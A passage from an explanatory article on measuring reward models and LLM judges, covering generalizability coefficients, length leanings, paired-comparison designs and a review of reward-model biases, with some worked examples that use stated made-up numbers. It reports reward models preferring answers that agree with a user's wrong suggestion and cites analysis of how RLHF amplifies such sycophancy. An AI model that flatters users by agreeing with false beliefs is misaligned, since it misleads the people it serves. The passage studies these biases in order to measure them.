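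For a reward model, losing the average score would matter little, because only differences between scores count. Losing the spread would matter more, because rescaling can hide the difference between a model that favors long answers by 2 logits and one that favors them by 0.2, and these models behave very differently.

The two rows for differences in how models order the outcomes together make up 21.3 percent of the variation. Most of that, 87.6 percent before rounding, changes with the instrument. To check whether the method alone could produce such a high share, Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which the instrument made no difference. In those simulations, the share attributed to the instrument averaged 27.8 percent and never exceeded 44.2 percent. In the real data, it stayed between 78 and 93 percent when any one instrument or model was left out.

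The 87.6 percent figure covers only differences between the models, so it does not mean that 87.6 percent of a model's preferences come from the instrument. Preferences that all five models share are in the outcome row, which is much larger than the model-by-outcome row. Both rows count as signal when measuring how one model orders the outcomes, so a single measurement has a reliability of (17.9 + 2.7)/100, or about 0.21. That is still poor, but it is four times the reliability for telling models apart.

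### How many instruments a reliable measurement needs

The *generalizability coefficient* is the share of variation in a measurement that would carry over to a fresh draw of instruments and repetitions. It runs from 0 to 1. For the differences between models, with $n_i$ instruments and $n_r$ repetitions of each, it is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{mo}}{\sigma^2_{mo} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mio}}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{e}}{n_i\, n_r}}$$

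Here $\sigma^2_{mo}$ is the model-by-outcome component, $\sigma^2_{mio}$ the three-way interaction and $\sigma^2_e$ the repetition noise. The instrument-by-outcome component is left out because it shifts all models equally. With one instrument used once, the coefficient is 2.7/(2.7 + 18.6 + 31.1), or about 0.05. With ten instruments used five times each, it is 2.7/(2.7 + 1.86 + 0.62), or about 0.52.

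| Instruments | Repetitions of each | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.52 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.81 |

Using ten instruments once each is as reliable as using five instruments five times each, and it takes fewer than half the measurements. Repetition reduces only the last term. With a single instrument, the coefficient cannot rise above about 0.12 no matter how many times the measurement is repeated, because repetition does not reduce the three-way interaction.

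Testing researchers often ask for a coefficient of 0.8 when a measurement will decide an individual case. Solving the formula for $n_i$ at five repetitions gives 4 × (18.6 + 31.1/5)/2.7, or about 37 instruments. Hung's unrounded variance components give 37.5, so in practice 38 instruments would be needed.

This calculation assumes that the instruments are a random sample from a large population of acceptable ones, and that new instruments would come from the same population. Both assumptions are doubtful here. Hung took or adapted four of the five instruments from earlier studies and wrote the self-prediction request for this one, and some of the instruments give much more similar results than others. Averaged over models, the outcome scores from forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99, and those from the two ramps at 0.86. Forced choice had essentially no correlation with the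 ramp with numbers (0.01). Thirty more variants of the forced choice would probably give similar results to one another without showing what a ramp would find, so the figure of 37 is only a rough indication that a handful of instruments is far too few.

Someone who cares only about these five instruments can treat them as *fixed*. The three-way interaction, averaged over the five, then counts as signal instead of error, and the coefficient rises from 0.35 to (2.7 + 3.72)/(2.7 + 3.72 + 1.24), or 0.84. The data are the same, but the coefficient now supports a much narrower claim, that repeating this exact procedure would give similar results. The same choice arises with LLM judges. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats judges as fixed because researchers usually pick them deliberately. A developer who will only ever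 use one reward model can reasonably treat it as fixed too, but would still want to treat the test prompts as a sample.

### The same calculation for LLM judges

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) applied the method to about 350,000 scores from LLM judges. Nine judges scored the answers of 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each) on a scale of 0 to 5. The systems are the objects of measurement, as Hung's models were, and the judges and questions are the facets.

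On questions from MT-Bench, a common test of chat models, the variance components were 0.044 for system, 0.286 for system by question, and 0.267 for system by question by judge. Anand's results imply a system-by-judge component of about 0.029, which arises when judges rank the systems differently. Adding questions doesn't reduce this component. With one judge, the coefficient was 0.46 for 30 questions and would approach 0.044/(0.044 + 0.029), or 0.60, with unlimited questions.

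The ceiling depends on which judges are on the panel. Removing a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate raised it to 0.80. It also depends on the task. When four judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, they ranked the systems almost identically and the ceiling was 0.99, although that test included only 11 systems. The judges also favored whichever answer came first, by 8.6 percentage points. A standard reward model scores each answer separately, so it has no such order effect, but different reward models may not agree as closely as these judges did.

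In essay scoring, the components can show that raters with similar severity still disagree. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compared two trained people with seven language models, all scoring 120 essays by 30 learners of Chinese. On the story-writing tasks, the severity component was 0.091 for the people and 0.036 for the models. The component for student, task and rater together, which also contains leftover noise, was 0.068 for the people and 0.311 for the models. So the models were closer to one another in average severity but less consistent about which students had written well. With two raters and two tasks of each type, the coefficient was 0.81 for people and 0.71 for models.

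The models in that study are now old, and its severity component is very imprecise because it is based on two people. Sunkavalli's audit found the opposite pattern, with judges varying much more in severity than trained raters. Still, that study shows why a developer should look at the interactions as well as the averages.

The method can describe users as well as raters. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, used a survey in which about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, roughly four weeks apart. After subtracting the average answer to each question, they found that 61.2 percent of the remaining variation was stable. People's general tendency to answer high or low accounted for 6.4 percentage points of that. The other 54.8 points were specific to a person and a question, and a language model given a detailed description of each person recovered only about a tenth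 of them. If preferences about AI answers have a similar structure, a user profile that never mentions length will be a weak guide to how long an answer the user wants.

### Reliability is not accuracy

A reliability coefficient is a ratio, so it depends both on how well things are measured and on how much they differ from one another. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows this with a set of short science answers for which the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked each answer against a list of ten claims. A standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, which contain no errors.

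A perfect judge would also have scored 0.52, so the coefficient doesn't measure the judge's accuracy. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72 percent, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. The coefficient also doesn't show the direction of the judge's errors, which could be found only by checking its verdicts against the correct ones. The judge accepted 10.4 percent of the claims that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1 percent of those that were present.

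Zhu's argument also applies to Hung's figure of 0.05. The five models that Hung kept had similar preferences, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.95 when averaged over instruments. When models have similar preferences, there is little model-by-outcome variation to detect, however good the instruments are. The three dropped models correlated less with most of the others, partly because Hermes gave so few usable answers. A more varied group might well have produced a higher coefficient with the same five instruments.

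Anand found a related gap using expert-rated summaries. Going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised the coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96, but rank agreement with the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71 and stopped improving well before the largest panel.

### Leanings that all raters share

Variance components describe a population of raters, and they have no sign. Suppose three reward models have length leanings of −0.2, 0 and 0.2 logits, and three others have leanings of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. The variance is 0.04 in both groups. The component alone cannot show which model has the strongest leaning, or that every model in the second group favors long answers. To measure individual raters, a developer would need estimates like those from the Rasch model. For LLM judges, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) likewise recommends using generalizability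 theory to plan the measurement and the Rasch model to find the raters that need correction.

As in the Rasch model, the analysis counts a leaning that all the raters share as quality. In the second group, this shared leaning is the average of 1.0. Counting it as quality can make the scores look more reliable. If true quality and noise each have a variance of 1.0, the reliability is 0.5. A shared length leaning that is unrelated to quality and adds 0.5 to the variance raises the reliability to 1.5/2.5, or 0.6, even though it makes the scores a worse guide to quality.

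Kishore built such a case with simulated data. Three simulated language models, all of which rewarded length, scored 120 requests by language learners using four versions of the prompt. The coefficient was 0.93, and the combined score agreed with simulated human raters well enough to pass the usual checks. The leaning appeared only when Kishore subtracted the human scores and compared the difference with length. Each standard deviation of length, about ten words, added 0.23 points on a six-level scale. Anand found a similar pattern with real judges. On the public benchmarks, length accounted for 13 to 17 percent of the variation between systems. Some of the effect may be deserved, since longer answers can be more complete.

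Hung's analysis of single outcomes has the same limitation. The models differed most reliably on human oversight, with a coefficient of 0.89. The model component was zero for four other outcomes, including weight deletion and keeping memories between conversations. This could mean that the models had no stable preference about their memories, but it would also happen if all five had an equally strong preference for keeping them. Hung notes that the result does not show indifference.

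Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine LLM judges were so strongly correlated that the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, compared with the less than one expected if their errors had been independent. About half of these shared errors came from overusing the label "contradiction". In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) propose rotating judges across questions so that their individual differences in strictness cancel out, but note that a bias shared by the whole panel remains in the average.

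One way around this is to analyze the scores' errors against an outside standard instead of the scores themselves. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons, and compared the ratings with how much each teacher's students learned. The models agreed with each other more than with expert observers. When Hardy and Kim divided up the squared errors, the choice of model explained about 7 percent of the variation and the choice of prompt about 2 percent. Models tended to err in the same direction on the same lesson, and keeping only the ratings on which several models agreed often worsened the match with student learning. Some of the error arises because student learning is a noisy measure of a teacher's skill, but measuring only agreement among the models would not have revealed the errors they shared.

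To test for the effect of length, a developer can also score a short and a long version of each answer. The average difference between the two scores includes any effect of length that all the reward models share. The developer can't tell from the scores alone whether that effect is a leaning, because that depends on what the users wanted.

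## A worked estimate of a reward model's leaning

Hung's crossed design also suits reward models. If several reward models score the same pairs of answers for users with different stated preferences, a developer can separate each model's leaning from its responsiveness to those preferences. The example here uses made-up numbers, with length as the feature because it is easy to measure and users often have an opinion about it.

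### Why overall severity cancels

British exam boards need to know whether the same grade takes equally good work at each board. In an older method, examiners judged whether each exam script was above or below a standard they had in mind, so a strict examiner and a lenient one could disagree about the same script. The boards later switched to paired comparisons, in which an examiner reads two scripts and picks the better one. Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, explains why an examiner's strictness then stops mattering, using a derivation that the psychometrician David Andrich published in 1978. Judge $J$'s impression of script $A$ is

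$$D_{JA} = S_A - F_J + e_{JA}$$

where $S_A$ is the script's quality, $F_J$ is the judge's severity and $e_{JA}$ is random error. The choice between two scripts depends on the difference:

$$D_{JA} - D_{JB} = S_A - S_B + e_{JA} - e_{JB}$$

Severity is in both impressions, so it drops out. The comparison itself removes it, without any statistical model.

The judges still have to share an idea of what makes a script better. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) state the same condition for their study in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*. In that study, 23 teachers and examiners compared 564 geography essays and produced a ranking with a reliability of 0.97. A judge who prefers long essays breaks the condition, and comparing essays in pairs does not remove that preference.

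For a reward model, take one prompt from one user. The score of answer $a$ can be written as

$$r(a) = q_a - \alpha + c + \lambda f_a + \omega s f_a$$

- $q_a$ is the quality of the answer.
- $\alpha$ is the reward model's overall severity.
- $c$ is any extra generosity towards this prompt or this user that applies to all answers alike.
- $f_a$ is +½ for a long answer and −½ for a short one.
- $s$ is +1 if the user asked for long answers, −1 if the user asked for short ones and 0 if the user stated nothing.
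- $\lambda$ is the leaning towards length, and $\omega$ is the responsiveness.

Subtracting the short answer's score from the long answer's gives

$$r(\text{long}) - r(\text{short}) = (q_{\text{long}} - q_{\text{short}}) + \lambda + \omega s$$

Both $\alpha$ and $c$ cancel because they are the same for the two answers, so only the reward model's interactions with features of the answers can affect the choice. If the answers have equal content, the quality difference is also zero, and the gap is $\lambda + \omega s$.

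Removing $c$ is useful because a stated preference is usually part of the prompt, and Bradley-Terry training leaves the constant for each prompt undetermined. If a developer scores one long answer twice, once after a request for long answers and once after a request for short ones, the difference between the scores doesn't reliably measure responsiveness, because it includes the difference between the two constants.

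Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, ran into this problem when they trained a language model to answer equally well whatever race or gender a prompt mentioned. Their reward model gave the same response a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person. An advantage that was the same for every response would have cancelled in training, but this one was larger for responses written to those prompts, so it did not fully cancel. They solved the problem by scoring responses to both kinds of prompt under the same prompt. Here, taking the gap between two answers' scores under one request serves the same purpose.

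The constants cancel only when comparing answers to the same prompt. They matter when developers use reward models to pick training data from a pool that covers many prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, subtracted from each score the average score of other answers to the same prompt, which left every within-prompt ranking unchanged. They then kept the top-scoring 30 percent of the pool. For all six reward models they tested, the kept answers were less helpful than those selected using the original scores, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale of 0 to 4. The subtraction had removed useful information about which prompts had good answers.

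### Leaning and responsiveness from three gaps

Now take a large set of prompts, each with a long and a short answer of equal content. The reward model scores every pair under three conditions, with these average gaps in logits:

| Stated preference | Mean gap (long minus short) | User gets the requested length |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers | +1.4 | 80% |
| None | +0.8 | (no request) |
| Short answers | +0.2 | 45% |

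The leaning is the midpoint between the values for the two opposite requests, (1.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.8. The responsiveness is half the distance between them, (1.4 − 0.2)/2 = 0.6. A regression with the requests coded as +1 and −1 gives the same two numbers. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) uses this coding to compare human and automated graders.

The users who stated no preference provide a check. If requests for long and short answers move the gap equally far in opposite directions, these users' gap should be at the midpoint of the other two groups' gaps, and it is. If their gap had been +0.2, that midpoint would still be 0.8, but the reward model would be following requests for long answers and ignoring requests for short ones, so a single figure for responsiveness would be misleading.

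The percentages come from the Bradley-Terry formula. For users who want short answers, the chance of getting one is $1/(1 + e^{0.2})$, or 45 percent. This assumes that the system picks between the two answers with Bradley-Terry probabilities, as reinforcement learning with $\beta = 1$ roughly would if the language model initially wrote both equally often. Best-of-two sampling would favor long answers much more strongly. If every pair had exactly the mean gap, it would always pick the long one.

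To see how much of the gaps comes from the leaning, square them and take the average over the two groups with a preference:

$$\frac{1.4^2 + 0.2^2}{2} = 1.00 = 0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.64 + 0.36$$

Leaning therefore accounts for 64 percent of the mean squared gap, and responsiveness accounts for the other 36 percent. With real data, noise inflates both squares, so a developer would have to estimate its contribution and subtract it.

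### An accuracy average hides the leaning

Suppose the developer removes the leaning by subtracting 0.8 from the score of every long answer. The gaps become +0.6 and −0.6, and both groups now get the length they asked for 65 percent of the time. Users who want short answers gain 20 points, and the others lose about 16. Average accuracy rises only from 63 to 65 percent, so a developer who looked only at the average could easily conclude that the leaning hardly mattered.

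Removing the leaning can even lower average accuracy. If 70 percent of users wanted long answers, accuracy would be 70 percent with the leaning and 65 percent without it. The two versions are equally accurate when about 56 percent of users want long answers. Above that share, a developer who chose by average accuracy would keep the leaning, even though it makes the model less accurate for the minority who want short answers.

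Breaking accuracy down by request would reveal the problem immediately, but only if the test set records what users asked for. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four models on real data and found a length bias in all but one, Skywork. It likewise warns that accuracy against human preferences can hide such differences between judges.

### The users' own choices as an anchor

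The calculation so far attributes any average push towards longer answers to the reward model's own leaning. But some people who ask for short answers may still pick the longer one when they see both. To find out, the developer has to let users from each group choose between the same pairs of answers.

Suppose users who want long answers choose the long one 77 percent of the time, a gap of +1.2 logits, and users who want short answers choose the short one 73 percent of the time, a gap of −1.0. Their shared taste for length is (1.2 − 1.0)/2 = 0.1, and their responsiveness is (1.2 + 1.0)/2 = 1.1. The reward model's push towards length is eight times as large, at 0.8, and its responsiveness is just over half that of users. Subtracting the users' 0.1 from the model's 0.8 leaves an anchored leaning of 0.7. Removing the leaning would not correct the low responsiveness, so both groups would still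 get their requested length 65 percent of the time, less often than they choose it themselves.

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of this form for LLM judges. A judge's score is a multiple $\beta$ of the human score plus a coefficient $\gamma$ for each feature on which the two may differ (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in reinforcement learning). With the numbers above, $1.4 = 1.2\beta + \gamma$ and $0.2 = -1.0\beta + \gamma$. Solving these gives $\beta = 0.55$, the under-response, and $\gamma = 0.75$, the anchored leaning. This $\gamma$ differs slightly from 0.7 because the model multiplies the users' shared taste by $\beta$ before subtracting it.

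When Maia Polo and colleagues fitted the model to six judges on two datasets, every judge had a negative coefficient for length. On 5,000 queries from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, the coefficients ran from −0.54 to −2.05. The judges had less of a taste for length than people did, though they may still have preferred longer answers. For example, if people have a taste for length of 1.0 and a judge has one of 0.4, the anchored leaning is −0.6, and removing the judge's 0.4 would move it further from the people it is meant to match. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore argue that corrections should be relative to human preferences.

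The direction of the effect is not settled. *Play Favorites* (2025) also used human scores as the reference and found that judges' scores rose with length. In Kishore's simulated data, length correlated at 0.38 with the human scores and at 0.56 with the language models' scores, so people shared part of the models' preference for length. These results don't transfer directly to a trained reward model, but they suggest that a developer can't guess the sign of an anchored leaning from the reputation of judges in general. According to *Play Favorites*, replacing the human scores with those of other judges would be circular unless the regression changed too.

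### Why the ratio is safer than raw units

Comparing 0.8 with 0.1 assumes that one point of reward corresponds to one logit of human choice. Bradley-Terry training is meant to produce that scale, but it may not hold when the reward model scores new prompts. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) gives each LLM judge its own multiplier on differences in quality, and one extension also varies the multiplier with the length of the question.

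The ratio of leaning to responsiveness avoids most of this problem. If the developer doubles all of a reward model's scores, its leaning doubles but every ranking stays the same, and so does the ratio. The ratio also has a direct meaning. For users who want short answers the gap is $\lambda - \omega$, which is positive when the ratio is above 1, so a ratio above 1 means that the leaning overrides their request on average. Models A and B in this table are the two from the 40-word and 300-word example near the beginning:

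| | Leaning | Responsiveness | Ratio | Leaning's share of squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model in the example | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 64% |
| The same, scores doubled | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.33 | 64% |
| Model A | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.50 | 69% |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0 | infinite | 100% |
| Users' own choices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 1% |

Model B has the smallest leaning of the reward models, but it is the only one that does not respond to requests at all. When responsiveness is close to zero, small errors change the ratio greatly, so the share in the last column is a steadier figure to report.

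The under-response could in principle be only a matter of units, since multiplying the reward model's scores by 1.83 would raise its responsiveness to the users' 1.1. But this would also raise the leaning to 1.47, and users who want short answers would then get them 41 percent of the time instead of 45. Rescaling leaves the ratio between the two unchanged, so it cannot give the reward model the users' ratio.

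How much the units matter depends on the training method. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that rescaling a prompt's rewards changes the balance between the reward and the penalty for moving away from the original model, unless the developer rescales $\beta$ to match. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, standardizes the scores within each prompt's group of answers, so a uniform rescaling has no effect.

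Researchers sometimes standardize the scores themselves. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how chatbots refuse requests, did this within each reward model before comparing them. Standardizing makes comparison easier, but the result depends on which answers are in the test. Adding some terrible answers widens the spread of scores and makes every standardized leaning look smaller. The ratio doesn't have this weakness because both of its parts come from the same pairs.

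It fails if the multiplier differs between requests, for instance if a request for long answers makes all the score gaps larger. A developer could check for this by scoring pairs of answers that differ only in correctness. The gap for each pair should be about the same under every request.

### Differences between users are the signal

An exam board wants to measure differences between candidates and treats differences between raters as error. Treating users as raters of the answers in the same way would be useless for personalization, because the disagreement between +1.2 and −1.0 would count as noise and the "true" gap would be the average, 0.1. A system built on that average would give length almost no weight, although nearly everyone in the example has a clear preference.

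For a reward model that serves individual users, the roles have to be reversed. The signal is how users' preferences change the ranking of answers. Anything the reward model adds to the ranking is error, including any leaning that all the reward models share, and so are differences in how well reward models follow requests. In the example, the signal makes up 99 percent of the users' mean squared gap and 36 percent of the reward model's.

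Linacre's *The Hierarchical Rater Model from a Rasch Perspective* distinguishes raters who act as independent experts from raters who act as scoring machines. This distinction fits users and reward models better than it fits most exams. Users are independent experts on what they want, so each additional user adds information. Reward models are supposed to be scoring machines that reproduce users' choices, so testing more of them shows how much they differ but adds no information about what users want.

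A Rasch analysis can overstate the precision of its estimates. Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, explain that the many-facet model treats every rating as separate evidence about the candidate. As an exam board adds raters, the estimate of the candidate's ability appears to grow more precise without limit, even though the candidate has answered no further questions. Similarly, 20 reward models scoring 50 pairs with five wordings of each request produce 5,000 gaps per request, but there are still only 50 pairs, so the developer should calculate the uncertainty from the pairs.

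### What the design needs

- **The same pairs for every kind of user and every reward model.** If users who want short answers mostly ask simple questions, a comparison of real conversations confuses the request with the question. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) is a forerunner. Its synthetic dataset has over 20,000 examples, in which the same prompt and answers appear with contexts that reverse the preference. It measures whether a model follows the context, and measuring a leaning as well would take pairs that differ in a known feature.
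- **Equal weight for opposite requests.** If three quarters of the test users wanted long answers, the plain average gap would be 1.1, not 0.8. According to Winsteps' *Extended Rater Representations*, the Rasch software can either report interactions without changing the main estimates or fit the two together. With unbalanced data, the first option would count part of the responsiveness as leaning.
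- **Several wordings of each request.** "Be brief" and "I only have two minutes" may have different effects. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested seven judges with typos, extra line breaks and synonyms in the prompt, and compared a judge with people only if its scores had stayed consistent. They treat a larger rewording as a new instrument that needs its own check.
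- **Human choices on the same pairs**, from people who actually hold each preference.

The design also needs answers that differ in length and nothing else, which is the hardest requirement to meet.

### When length comes with other features

If the long answers are also better, the gap contains $q_{\text{long}} - q_{\text{short}}$ as well as the leaning, and we can't separate the two using the scores alone. A measured leaning of 0.8 might be 0.5 leaning and 0.3 difference in quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves this for models in which every answer has its own quality and a fixed length. Adding some amount to the quality of every long answer and subtracting it from the length coefficient leaves every prediction unchanged. In 48 sets of real verdicts from LLM judges, every value of the coefficient fit the data equally well, even with 26 times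 as many comparisons. The researchers could estimate the coefficient once they treated a terse and an elaborated version of the same content as equal in quality.

In the crossed design, a difference in quality affects the gap equally under both requests, so it cancels when the developer subtracts one gap from the other and doesn't change the responsiveness. It can still distort the leaning, but the human anchor helps correct for that. If the long answers really are better by 0.3, the users' own midpoint should also rise by about 0.3, and subtracting it from the reward model's midpoint removes the effect of quality.

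A developer can also make an answer longer in several ways. In pairs with equal content, GPT-4o-mini always preferred the version with authoritative-sounding but empty elaboration, yet it penalized obvious filler. A developer who added filler could therefore measure a leaning with the opposite sign from one who added such elaboration. Long answers also tend to contain more hedges and more formatting. If length contributed 0.5 and hedging 0.3, and every long answer hedged, the measured leaning would be 0.8, and no analysis of those pairs could separate the two contributions. Separating them would take additional pairs in which length and hedging vary independently. Maia Polo and colleagues started with 47 features of real answers and merged those that were strongly correlated. They describe their coefficients as associations, not causal effects.

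Correcting for a leaning can improve a judge, but it can do harm if the supposed leaning reflects real quality. Xu and colleagues used human labels to fit a correction for length and formatting on one set of adversarial pairs, in which the worse answer looks more attractive. The correction raised a judge's agreement with people from 58 to 86 percent. On news summaries, where people also rated longer ones higher, a correction without such labels reduced the share of the best summaries that the judge found from 52 to 43 percent. Xu and colleagues suggest testing each correction on a few trusted comparisons first. With at least ten of these, the test never approved a correction where length was a legitimate sign of quality. However, with 40 comparisons it approved only 59 percent of the corrections that were justified.

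### Published models that estimate bias and quality together

The closest published model, from *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026), combines a Bradley-Terry equation for pairwise verdicts with a many-facet Rasch equation for scores. The two equations share one ability parameter for each language model under test. The model also estimates the judge's severity and its biases for position, length and models from its own family. On MT-Bench, the length coefficient was 0.16 (95 percent interval 0.06 to 0.27) and the same-family coefficient was 0.41, with no interval given. The position estimate was −0.17, but its interval includes zero, so the evidence for that bias is weak.

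This model assigns quality to each language model rather than to each answer, so length can vary while quality stays fixed. This avoids the problem that Xu and colleagues describe, but it requires assuming that a language model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones, which may well be false on hard questions. The model also leaves out users. The data don't record what anyone asked for, so a coefficient of 0.16 could mean that the reward model overrides many people's requests or nobody's.

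Dubois and colleagues use more general regressions, which could include users if one more interaction were added, between the grader, the length of the answer and the stated preference. They also use simulated data in their worked examples, and they suggest treating an effect as negligible if its whole interval falls within about 0.18 logits of zero. With enough data, the users' shared taste of 0.1 might count as negligible, but the reward model's 0.8 is far outside that range.

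*DIAL* (2026) estimates LLM judges' order effects in one stage and their alignment with people in another, and carries the uncertainty from both into the result. Separate stages would suit the crossed design, because reward scores are much easier to collect than human choices. With 100 independent human choices in each group, the estimate of users' shared taste for length would have a standard error of about 0.16. That is precise enough to show that a reward model's 0.8 is too high, but not to tell whether users share any taste for length.

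## Style leanings in five reward models

The crossed design needs pairs of answers that differ in one feature and little else. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) built such pairs for length and hedging, and ran related tests for agreement with the user and for familiar phrasing. They tested five trained reward models, not LLM judges. Three are from Skywork, which used the same training method on different language models, and one is from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth is an older OpenAssistant model from 2023, built on a small language model called DeBERTa.

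The regressions in the previous section use unedited answers, so they can only be as reliable as their measure of quality. A controlled test doesn't need this measure because it changes one feature of an answer while keeping correctness the same. Any change in the ranking must then come from that feature or from something else the edit introduced. However, edited answers may not resemble the ones that language models normally write.

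### Length

The length test uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Fein and colleagues had a small Llama model attempt each problem 100 times and kept one correct and one incorrect solution, with average lengths of 171 and 184 words. The Llama model then rewrote the correct solution with more explanation and context, which brought its average length to 477 words. A reward model with no length leaning should rank the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution is the original or the longer rewrite.

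| Reward model | Correct solution wins, original length | Correct solution wins, verbose version | Correlation of score and length on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 |
| Skywork (Qwen3 0.6B) | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 |
| Skywork (Qwen3 8B) | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1 8B) | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 |
| Allen Institute (Llama 3.1 8B) | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 |

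The OpenAssistant model couldn't distinguish correct from incorrect math solutions when their lengths were similar, and mostly chose the longer one when they weren't. The four newer models favor shorter solutions. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a bias toward long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. The problems don't specify a length, but anyone who asks one presumably wants the right answer. When a model scores a short wrong solution above a long correct one, its leaning overrides that preference rather than only settling a choice the user left open.

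Some of the drop may be deserved, because a small model that pads out a solution can also introduce mistakes or bury the result. The test also covers only one way of lengthening an answer, and others could give different results. A drop of 25 percentage points doesn't give the size of the leaning in logits, because the same leaning causes more reversals in a reward model that scores right and wrong answers close together. These figures therefore can't be used to calculate the ratio of leaning to responsiveness.

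The last column gives the correlation between score and length for unedited answers. Scores rise with length for all five models, including the four that penalize verbosity in the controlled test. Two likely reasons are that longer answers in the benchmark may be better and that the correlation mixes scores from different prompts, which aren't strictly comparable. Someone who had only these correlations would probably try to make the newer models penalize length even more.

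### Hedging

For hedging, Fein and colleagues used four sets of questions with known answers. They wrote each answer either as a plain statement or with an opening that expresses some doubt. In their view, a good reward model should rank the plain correct answer first, followed by the hedged correct answer, the hedged wrong answer and the plain wrong answer.

None of the five models did this reliably. Hedging only the correct answer made it beat the wrong one less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the OpenAssistant model to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. Hedging a wrong answer rarely helped it either. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the Skywork model based on Llama preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer only 2.4 percent of the time. On another question set, PlausibleQA, however, the Allen Institute's model preferred the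 hedged wrong answer 63 percent of the time.

The Skywork Llama model's penalty for hedging hardly depends on whether the model can identify the correct answer. On MMLU, it scored the plain version of a correct answer above the hedged version 99.7 percent of the time on questions it ranked correctly and 98.6 percent on questions it got wrong. The penalty would make some sense if it appeared only where the model could identify the correct answer.

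The order of options within a question also affected accuracy. The four newer models were more accurate when the question listed the correct answer first, while the OpenAssistant model was more accurate when the correct answer came last. This differs from LLM judges' preference for the first of two answers.

### Agreement with a wrong suggestion

The agreement test changes the user's message and keeps the answers the same. Fein and colleagues took questions on which a reward model already gave the correct option its highest score, and added a sentence in which the user suggests a wrong answer. The rate at which models then preferred the wrong answer ranged from 24 percent for Skywork's Qwen3 8B model to 63 percent for OpenAssistant. The rate also varied by subject. For the Skywork Llama model, it was 12 percent on PlausibleQA and 51 percent on math.

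The 63 percent probably overstates how much the OpenAssistant model defers to users. When the user suggested the right answer, the model's accuracy fell from 100 percent (guaranteed by the choice of questions) to 60 percent, so it seems to change its ranking whenever the prompt changes. That explanation doesn't fit the Allen Institute's model, which picked the correct answer 99.6 percent of the time after a right suggestion but the wrong one 58 percent of the time after a wrong suggestion.

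How much this matters after training depends on the language model as well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the change in the share of answers that agree with a user's false belief:

$$\text{change} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Here $p$ is the share of answers that agree before training, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over agreeing and correcting answers, and $Z$ is the average over all answers. Suppose that agreeing answers score 1, correcting answers score 0 and $\beta = 1$. If the language model agreed 30 percent of the time before training, it will agree 54 percent of the time afterwards. If it agreed only 1 percent of the time, that will rise to 2.7 percent. The same leaning in the reward model therefore increases agreement by many more percentage points when the language model's answers were already mixed.

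Because the averages are of $e^{\beta r}$, not $r$, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can raise the rate of agreement even if agreeing answers score lower on average. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement, just large enough to keep agreement with false beliefs from rising during training.

### Familiar phrasing

Language models have recognizable ways of writing, and a reward model could favor the phrasing of particular ones. To test this, Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers to real user prompts and calculated how probable each answer was under ten open language models. For each model, they took the answer's log probability, adjusted for length, and subtracted the median of the other nine models' values. The difference is high when an answer is more typical of that model than of the rest. They then correlated these differences with the reward scores.

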